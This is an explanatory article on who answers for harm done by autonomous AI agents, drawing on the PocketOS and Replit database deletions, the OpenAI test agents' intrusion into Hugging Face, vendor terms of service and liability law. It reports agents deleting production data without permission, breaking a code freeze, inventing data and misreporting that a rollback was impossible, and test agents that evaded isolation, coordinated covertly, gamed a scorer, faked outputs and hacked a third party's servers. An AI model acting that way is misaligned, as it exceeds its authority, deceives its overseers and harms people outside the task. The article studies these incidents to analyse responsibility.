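# Accountability for the actions of autonomous AI systems

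## The systems, the parties and the kinds of responsibility

Accountability for the actions of autonomous AI systems concerns who must answer for harm done by software that acts with little human supervision. The systems at issue are AI agents, which are built on AI models and plan and carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and calling other software. Companies use agents to write and test code, update customer records and change the servers that run their own products. An agent that makes a mistake in these systems can destroy data within seconds, as one did when it deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. Usually several companies have made decisions that allowed the harm.

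### What an AI agent does

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares it to a vending machine, which produces a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. An AI agent receives a goal and its model works out the steps, so neither the company that trained the model nor the company using the agent can fully predict them.

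These systems are built around the kind of model used in chatbots, which on its own can only produce text. Engineers wrap the model in a second program, called a harness or scaffolding. The harness picks out requests in the model's text, such as a request to open a file or run a command, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual page for the company's coding agent, describes a three-phase loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. An agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. A longer task can involve dozens of actions. The engineer using the agent can interrupt at any point but does not have to watch it work.

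Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set a practical threshold. A product had to be able to make at least three tool calls (requests to other software) without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things there as well as view them.

People tend to treat write access as part of an agent's autonomy, but the two are separate. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it can choose its own steps without a human's approval. Write access is part of the action-space. An agent with full write access can wreck a database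 during a short, closely defined task, while an agent that can only read the database can't delete anything even if it runs unsupervised all night.

### One task, from instruction to live system

Suppose an engineer at an online shop types, "The order page is slow. Find out why and fix it." The harness passes this to the model, along with any standing instructions the shop has saved for the agent.

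The agent is running on the engineer's own computer, in the folder that holds the shop's code. An agent such as Claude Code can read the files in that folder and use the terminal, the window in which engineers type commands. Anthropic says Claude Code can do anything the engineer could do from the command line. The model looks through the code and finds that every visit to the order page sets off a slow search through all past orders.

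The remedy is an index, a lookup list that speeds up such searches, and it has to go into the database itself. The database is on rented servers elsewhere and accepts only programs that present a credential, which is a password or a long string of characters. Engineers often leave credentials in configuration files, which the agent has just been reading. If the agent finds a credential with full rights, it has those rights too, because the database server checks only the credential, not whether a person or a model is using it.

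Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a program or person only the access its task needs. IMDA recommends it as the default for agents and adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. In the shop's case, a key that worked only on a test copy of the database would have kept the agent away from the real orders.

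The agent then writes the command. Engineers normally try a change on a test copy before applying it to "production", the live system that serves customers. The commands for the two systems may differ by a single word. The harness's settings determine whether it runs the command at once or stops to ask. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before file edits and terminal commands. In auto mode, the usual starting mode in recent versions, a classifier (a program that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, and the agent does not ask the engineer.

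Then the database server executes the command. The page loads faster if the model got it right, but if the command deletes a table instead of adding an index, orders vanish while customers are still placing them. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the engineer can reverse a bad edit to the code. Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover databases, deployments (releases of new code to live servers) or other remote systems. Recovery there depends on whether someone has set up backups.

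### The parties, in the order in which they decide

Most of the choices that shaped the command were made before it ran. The *developer*, the company that trains the AI model, made the earliest ones. Its training affects how the model handles a vague instruction and whether it tends to stop before a destructive step. There are few such companies. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products relied on three model families: GPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google.

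The *tool provider* sells the product through which the model acts, such as a coding assistant. It writes the harness and chooses the default settings, which many customers never change. The Chinese company Tencent describes the defaults of its coding agent, CodeBuddy, in a case study that IMDA published. The agent can read files without approval, but it needs approval to edit a file or run a terminal command. Approval to edit lasts until the end of the session, while approval to run a command is permanent for the project or the command.

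The *infrastructure provider* hosts the servers, databases or code that the agent acts on. It issues the keys and decides how narrowly a customer can restrict them, whether a deletion needs a second confirmation and where backups are stored.

The *operator* is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access. In this example, that is the shop. The operator decides whether an agent should have access to production at all. In the EU's AI Act, "operator" covers a much wider group, including makers, deployers, importers and distributors (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's nearest term is "deployer", which excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. Here, "operator" includes them.

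The *engineering team* configures the agent, reviews its changes and runs the systems it touches. Its members may work for the operator or for another company alongside it. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*, the engineer sets the objective and keeps control over what enters the shared code, while the agent works autonomously in between. IMDA divides the work inside an organisation further. Leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, and security teams set the minimum protections.

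The *user* gives the instruction. In the shop, the user is on the engineering team and could have checked which key the agent was using, whereas a shopper who types a request into the shop's customer-service agent could not have done so.

The last kind of party is the *third party*, someone who is harmed but has no contract with any company behind the agent. If the shop's agent broke into another firm's server, that firm would be a third party. Herbosch illustrates how this position differs by comparing a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car, and so has some say over the risk, with a hospital patient who has no say because they do not know that an AI system is involved in their treatment.

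One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and sells Claude Code. Tencent is developer, tool provider and operator, because it has its own AI models, builds CodeBuddy and has its own engineers use it. Other products divide the roles among several companies. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a kit that runs on OpenAI's models and lets customers assemble their own agents. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. For example, the customer cannot inspect the model, and the platform cannot anticipate every use.

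### Causing harm, deserving blame, being accountable, being liable

In everyday speech "responsible" covers at least four things, and arguments about AI agents often slide from one to another.

An action causes harm if it leads to that harm, directly or through other events. The agent's command caused the orders to vanish, and so did the engineer's earlier instruction and the decision to leave a powerful key in a file. Many people cause harm without deserving blame, which is a moral judgement that a person or organisation acted wrongly, knew or should have known better, and could have done otherwise.

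The standard account of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Consequences need not follow in every case, but Bovens insists that they be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information.

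Bovens had public officials in mind, but his definition applies well enough to companies, and it is stricter than ordinary usage. A tool provider that publishes a frank blog post after an accident has been transparent, but it is accountable in this sense only if some customer, court or regulator can ask follow-up questions and act on the answers. A forum faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands when many people contributed to an outcome and outsiders cannot tell who did what. It can then hold the organisation to account as a whole or try to judge each individual's part.

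Liability is narrower again: a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty.

A small case shows how far the four kinds of responsibility can diverge. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. The user's request set off the agent's actions, which caused the harm. It is hard to blame him for wanting a place, unless he had reason to expect the agent to hack the system. He is still accountable to the gym, because it could demand an explanation from him and bar him from its classes, although the developer is probably better placed to explain why the model acted as it did. The person who lost the place missed one class, and a court deciding liability might find no loss worth compensating.

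### Four grounds of liability

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, explains that this liability depends largely on whether a reasonable person in the same position could have foreseen that kind of harm. The injured party generally has to prove both that the other party was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage.

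*Strict liability* is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. Courts usually reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities. The injured party still has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm, but does not have to show that the defendant made a mistake.

*Product liability* requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm the defect causes. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Council of the EU, 2024), software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

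*Liability under contract* arises when one party breaks a promise to another, and the contract can also cap or exclude either side's liability. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a law firm's summary of a 2026 statement by English legal experts, says that a contract will often allocate the risk between an AI provider and its user. Where there is no contract, liability often depends on negligence.

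The grounds available for a claim depend heavily on who was harmed and where. The EU directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. It compensates only individuals, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes. The online shop therefore could not use it to recover the value of its lost order records and would have to rely on its contracts or on negligence. A private person who lost family photographs might have a claim under the directive. In the UK, the Law Gazette reports that strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act does not extend to pure software.

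### Looking back and looking forward

All four grounds apply after something has gone wrong, when the law settles who pays. Responsibility can also mean a duty to prevent harm, and IMDA's division of tasks among leaders, product teams and security teams assigns duties of this kind. The two kinds of responsibility affect each other. Bovens classes accountability as retrospective but notes that people who expect a bad verdict adjust their conduct in advance.

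They can point to different parties, however. After the shop's accident, a customer would most naturally turn to the shop, which could have restricted the key. But the shop cannot retrain the model, rewrite the harness or add a waiting period to the hosting company's delete command.

The main positions differ on how to assign both kinds of responsibility when an agent does harm that nobody intended. They disagree on whether the operator should answer because it put the agent to work, the developer should pay however careful it was, or responsibility should follow fault and control. They also differ on whether there are cases in which no one meets the conditions for responsibility, the "liability gaps" that Wiggin's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law* describes.

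## Three incidents and the decisions behind them

How hard it is to assign responsibility for an agent's actions depends partly on how many companies shaped what it could do. Four companies had made such decisions before an agent deleted the PocketOS database in April 2026. In a similar deletion in July 2025, one company, Replit, supplied both the agent and the servers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had no part in the test.

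### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and fleets. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its account within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Both companies had a stake in who was blamed, so the points they agree on are the most reliable.

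They agree that PocketOS had an access token for Railway's API, which lets other programs send Railway commands. The token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, and it was stored in a file on a computer where an AI agent was working. On Friday 24 April the agent found the token. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it used the token to send a command deleting a volume, the storage disk that held the production database. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once.

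The details of what came before come from Crane's own account. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding assistant, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the product, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, found this one in a file unrelated to the job, and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

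PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete production data, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone there had known. Crane also says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project. A token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from production. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. The ordinary tokens on the list also differ only in which parts of an account they open, and Abdelwahab mentions none that would allow changes to domains but forbid deletions.

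Railway had also decided how deletion worked. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent through the API took effect immediately. Crane says that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Other people at Railway knew that it was possible. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and pointed to the documentation.

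Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so wiping the volume also deleted them. Its documentation said so, though Crane calls the warning buried. The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental staff had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

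The permanent damage was much smaller than Crane feared. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, by Crane's account, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible.

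Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were built into a platform that many other companies use. Crane said that the guardrails Cursor advertised against destructive commands did not work, and that a Cursor employee had admitted a serious bug in a related protection in December 2025. The complaint against Cursor is hard to judge because Crane did not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands. If the setting was on, Cursor's product failed, but if someone at PocketOS had turned it off, part of the decision was theirs.

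Crane deferred the question of Anthropic's responsibility and said that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Railway described its own design as part of the problem and has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

The contracts did not match who had made which decisions. PocketOS was a customer of Cursor and Railway, and used Anthropic's model through Cursor. The rental companies had a contract with PocketOS, which had chosen the agent and stored the token but had not designed the delete command. The people waiting for their cars had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor, Railway or Anthropic.

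### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service for vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI agent in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, points out that the app, the database and the agent were all on Replit. Lemkin therefore had one supplier, while PocketOS had several.

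Most of what the public knows comes from Lemkin's own posts. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without permission, and then returned to find the database gone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. Replit had built the service in a way that allowed this, and Masad acknowledged it fairly directly, calling the deletion unacceptable and something that "should never be possible".

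The freeze in July 2025, which Fortune described as a protective measure meant to prevent changes to production systems, was only an instruction in a chat. Nothing in Replit's software stopped the agent from violating it. Two days after reporting the deletion, Lemkin complained that there was no way to enforce a freeze. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he said the agent broke a new freeze within seconds of that complaint.

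Lemkin had some warning. The Register reports that he had already accused the agent of covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, but kept using it. An experienced engineer might have stopped using it or moved the real records elsewhere. But Replit was selling to people without that experience. It called itself the safest place for vibe coding and promoted the service with the story of a manager who had no coding skills. A customer like that might not have known to keep development and production separate, and Replit did not separate them automatically at the time.

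The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed this at first, then tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. As The Stack noted, Replit had explained in its beginners' documentation that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such answers.

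News reports put the loss at records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* traces the exact figures, 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, to the agent's reply to Lemkin. Those figures may well be right, but the agent had been wrong about the rollback.

SFist (2025) reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced changes, including separating development from production databases. Only one supplier was involved, so there was no dispute between suppliers. A customer with a smaller following might not have had an answer from the chief executive within days. Coverage hardly mentioned the developer of the underlying model. Fortune, The Register and Tom's Hardware all treated the agent as Replit's and did not say who had trained the model.

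### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In this case, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and it employed the engineering team. It was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. The test has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), starts well before the attack. During training in May and June, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service, and the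 company resumed the tests. The leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI had also chosen to run the test with fewer safeguards than its customers get. In its first statement, on 21 July, it said it had left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking activity because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. That is a sensible reason to leave out the classifiers, since testers learn little about whether a model could complete a task if it refuses to try. It is a weaker reason to leave out monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not affect the model's abilities. OpenAI already had systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag bad behaviour, but it did not run them on these tests.

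OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a serious admission, but by August OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by one of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in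 order to trick it. OpenAI found that the agents had misunderstood its scoring and gained nothing from the extra work.

The researchers' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the extent of the damage. The public relies mainly on the two companies' own accounts of those subjects.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its staff had found more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The company reported the break-in to the police. It later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to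 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Xinhua's report on California's November lawsuit over the incident.

OpenAI also reported that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Beyond Hugging Face, the agents took control of part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected.

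Hugging Face made decisions too. Its systems had security flaws, which it later fixed. But leaving a flaw in software is different from running hundreds of agents trained to exploit flaws, and OpenAI did not try to shift the blame. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and named weaknesses in its training, monitoring and handling of early warnings.

Hugging Face became more critical of OpenAI over the summer. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, first thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. In August he told Fortune that it was unclear why any leading AI company would not constantly monitor its agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". Hugging Face has also demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

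### What an agent's confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent listed principles it had violated and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Replit's agent wrote a similar text for Lemkin, saying it had "panicked". News reports quoted both at length.

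These replies are weak evidence of what caused the deletions. A model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text that plausibly follows from the conversation so far. By the time Crane asked, the conversation could include the agent's instructions, the commands it had run and the news that the data was gone. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation, and equally likely whether the agent had mistaken one volume for another or had reproduced a common fix from its training data without any representation of what the volume held.

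The model also can't reliably inspect the computation that produced the earlier command. It can reread the command and any reasoning it wrote down beforehand, which an engineer can also read, but the rest of the confession is a reconstruction.

A question can influence how an agent reconstructs what happened. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent to confirm that it had deleted the whole database during a freeze and without permission, which supplied most of the answer. The agent's reply included the word "panicked", which people often use to excuse a mistake, but that isn't evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion.

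In the PocketOS text, the agent also confessed to breaking a rule that, as quoted, did not cover what it had done. The rule, the only specific one quoted, forbids destructive commands in git, a program engineers use to track versions of their code. The agent had deleted the volume by sending a request to Railway, without using git. Crane cited the confession as proof that Cursor's safeguards had failed. They may have failed, but showing it would take Cursor's settings and logs. Futurism warned at the time that Crane's account relied heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

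A confession can still give investigators something to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not verified whether staging and production shared a volume, and an engineer could look that up in Railway's records.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an apology, because the agent writes it before anyone has accused it of anything and investigators can compare it with what the agent did next. OpenAI's researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of this kind, so they could look for patterns across many agents. One agent in OpenAI's account wrote during the attack that it was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal. But like an apology, this reasoning is generated text, and it can leave out what drove the behaviour. The surrounding records can also be false. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately faked the output of a command in more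 than 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes the researchers saw were tests that were easy to spot.

### Who controlled what

Settings, credentials and contracts are stronger evidence than a confession, and they can be traced to people's choices. In the PocketOS case, different companies made those choices, and each could see only part of the system. In the second case, Replit controlled nearly everything that mattered, and in the third, OpenAI controlled everything on the agents' side.

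| | PocketOS | Replit | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Anthropic trained it; PocketOS used it through Cursor | Replit supplied it as part of its agent | OpenAI |
| **Access** | PocketOS created and stored the token; Railway set what the token could do | Replit, which let the agent reach the live database | OpenAI for the test; Hugging Face for its own servers |
| **Environment** | Railway ran the servers; PocketOS ran its product on them | Replit | OpenAI ran the test systems; Hugging Face ran the servers that the agents attacked |
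| **Backups** | Railway stored them; PocketOS could have kept recent copies elsewhere | Replit provided the rollback; Lemkin could start it | Each company for its own systems; backups played no part |
| **Oversight** | PocketOS, with the approval settings and guardrails that Cursor provided | Lemkin, through chat; Replit provided no enforceable freeze | OpenAI for its agents; Hugging Face for intrusions into its servers |

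## The view that the operator answers for its agent

The most familiar view is that whoever puts an agent to work should pay for its mistakes. PocketOS would then bear the loss of its own database, because it ran an agent on a computer that held a powerful token. This responsibility comes with operating the agent, so a developer can bear it too. OpenAI, for example, would answer to Hugging Face because it was running the test.

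Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4 argues in the TechRadar article *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that an organisation that deploys an agent cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted independently. Her reason is that the organisation has decided what the agent can access, which tools it has and what limits apply to it.

Existing law also tends to support this view. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to use agency law, the rules on when one party answers for another that acts on its behalf. Courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as a legal actor and will probably ask whether the person or company that deployed it authorised what it did. Since January 2026 a California statute, AB 316, has stopped defendants who built,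 altered or only used an AI system from blaming the system itself for the harm. The statute doesn't settle whether the developer or the operator is liable.

### Five claims about the operator

The argument rests on the claims that the operator chooses the agent's task, grants its access, knows what the data is worth, can keep backups and benefits from the work. If these claims are true, the operator can usually prevent or limit a loss more cheaply than anyone else. It also seems fair that a business that keeps the savings from an agent's work should pay for the accidents the agent causes.

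The operator chooses the task but not the steps the agent takes, and nobody at PocketOS asked for a deletion. Defenders of the view can point to employment law, under which employers generally answer for what their staff do in the course of their work, including mistakes nobody ordered. The comparison is good up to a point, but employers select and train their staff, whereas the developer trains the model and the tool provider can alter the product after the operator has tested it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, allow software updates without advance notice.

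The claim about access is harder to judge. PocketOS stored the token but, by its founder's account, did not know it could be used to delete production data. It is hard to blame a customer for granting a power it could not see. Still, PocketOS is a software company, and it could have reduced the risk without understanding the token by running the agent on a machine with no production credentials. The customers Replit was courting had no coding skills and probably could not have taken that precaution, and Replit ran both their development and their production systems.

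Operators nearly always know best what their own data is worth, which is a good reason to let them decide how much protection to buy. Railway's server deletes a volume of live bookings the same way it deletes one of test data, but PocketOS knew that people would be arriving for their cars on Saturday morning. This reason no longer applies once the agent gets into someone else's systems. OpenAI could not have known what the datasets on Hugging Face's servers were worth to the customers who had stored them there.

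An operator that keeps a recent backup with a second company can survive almost any deletion, whoever caused it, and the backup costs little compared with losing the database. PocketOS relied instead on Railway's backups, which were stored on the same volume as the data. A careful engineer could have learned this from the documentation, but most people who see the word "backup" assume that the copy will outlast the original, and many small companies pay a host so that they don't have to study how it stores things. Backups also don't help against theft, because restoring a file does not make its contents secret again.

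Operators get most of the benefit from an agent's work, but vendors collect fees and sometimes data. For example, under its consumer terms, Anthropic may train models on what users type and what Claude produces unless users opt out. The operator's benefit is therefore a reason for it to bear some of the loss, but only a weak reason for it to bear all of the loss.

The case for holding the operator responsible is good when the operator is a business that understands its own systems and loses its own data, but much less convincing when the operator is a beginner who relied on the vendor's description of the product.

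### What the terms of service say

Vendors' standard contracts rarely draw that distinction. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including Cursor, Replit, GitHub Copilot and the products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Treude chose the tools from an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants and from industry summaries, keeping those with public terms. Two researchers separately read the documents as they stood on 12 February 2026 and sorted the clauses by subject: who owns the output, who is responsible and liable, what the vendor may do with data, and how far the terms anticipate automated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

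This method shows what vendors wrote. A court might refuse to enforce some of it, and a large customer can often negotiate something better.

Under all nine providers' terms, users got rights in the output and responsibility for whether it was correct and lawful. Some vendors also required an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Replit's users had to cover any loss that Replit suffered from their use of the platform. Read literally, this wording would make a customer pay if an outsider sued Replit over damage that Replit's own agent did while working for that customer. Cursor's users had to defend its maker, Anysphere, against claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of the law or content they had submitted. JetBrains required an indemnity for claims about a user's inputs and outputs.

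Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. The terms exclude liability for almost every kind of damage, even foreseeable damage, and cap any remaining liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120, however large the loss. The user must also indemnify the company for losses arising from the use of the service. These clauses apply only as far as the law permits, and some jurisdictions don't allow all of them. Separate commercial terms cover businesses that build on Claude through its API.

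An indemnity can also protect the customer. Treude found that OpenAI offered one to enterprise customers for some claims about output, but withheld it from customers who had disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. The 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) still contains that exception. The indemnity covers only claims that the output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright, so a company that lost its database would get nothing from it, even with every safety feature switched on.

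The two companies' terms have changed little on these points since Treude read them. Anthropic's October 2025 version was still in force in July 2026. OpenAI's November version has a section on agents that could serve as a summary of the operator view. Under that section, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, are responsible for the actions it takes for them, and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

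### Why the contract usually decides

A customer who thinks these terms are unfair might try to avoid them by suing for negligence. Negligence is part of tort law, which deals with wrongs that do not depend on a contract. But under the economic loss rule, courts often refuse to compensate in tort for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury to a person or damage to property. If a careless driver crashes into a shop, the shop can claim for the damaged wall and for the sales it lost during repairs, but it usually cannot claim for lost sales if the driver only blocks the road and keeps shoppers away.

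The rule also stops one side of a contract from using a tort claim to escape the bargain, since the two sides could have decided who would carry the risk and set the price to match. In Georgia, the rule generally prevents tort claims for purely financial losses arising from a contract, according to TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*.

The economic loss rule usually works against someone whose database has been deleted, because nobody is hurt, the disks still work, and the loss consists of missed business and days spent rebuilding records. A claimant can argue that data is property and that wiping it is damage, but courts have disagreed about that. If the argument fails, the customer is left with a claim under the contract, which probably caps liability. PocketOS would have to start from its agreements with Cursor and Railway. It reached Anthropic's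 model through Cursor, so a claim against Anthropic would more likely be in negligence, where the economic loss rule could bar it.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The largest current test of such a cap involves ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its Falcon product, and more than eight million Windows computers stopped working. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, which affected some 1.3 million passengers. Delta says it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and lost more than $500 million. The companies' 2022 contract capped CrowdStrike's liability and excluded indirect losses, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025).

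CrowdStrike's defence relies partly on the operator view. It blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's old computer systems and refusal of help. The argument has some merit, since American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five. Delta replies that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and installed it even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates.

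In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of the suit to continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today wrote that the judge had dismissed most of it. The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She wrote that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have agreed to avoid the rule. But she let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and computer trespass (unauthorised access to a computer). Delta argues that these claims rest on duties CrowdStrike had regardless of the contract.

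These claims matter because courts in many US states will not enforce a cap against gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. It is undecided whether Delta can get past CrowdStrike's cap, which CrowdStrike's lawyer expects to limit any award to single-digit millions of dollars. According to CrowdStrike, as reported in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely recognise between businesses. Georgia judges must also let a claim continue at this stage unless they are certain it cannot succeed, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win.

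CrowdStrike said in its quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026 that Delta's suit, filed 18 months earlier, was still in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. A small company could rarely afford to litigate for that long over a capped sum. The cybersecurity expert Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management in 2024 that such caps leave the customer with a "nominal victory" that costs more than it brings in.

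Even with the cap, CrowdStrike recorded $18.1 million in legal and other costs connected with the outage, net of insurance, in those three months alone. That is more than CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to recover, though the figure includes costs from all the disputes over the outage.

Delta's best argument is that CrowdStrike entered Delta's computers without permission. An agent's operator would find that argument hard to use, because the operator has usually given the agent access. At PocketOS, the agent used a valid token that PocketOS had created. A vendor that changed an agent's permissions against the operator's settings would be in a position closer to CrowdStrike's.

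### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract binds only its parties. PYMNTS reports that, according to lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, arrangements between vendors and the businesses using their tools "do not bind consumers or regulators". So a person harmed by an agent can ignore the liability cap in the operator's contract with its vendor, and will often turn first to the operator.

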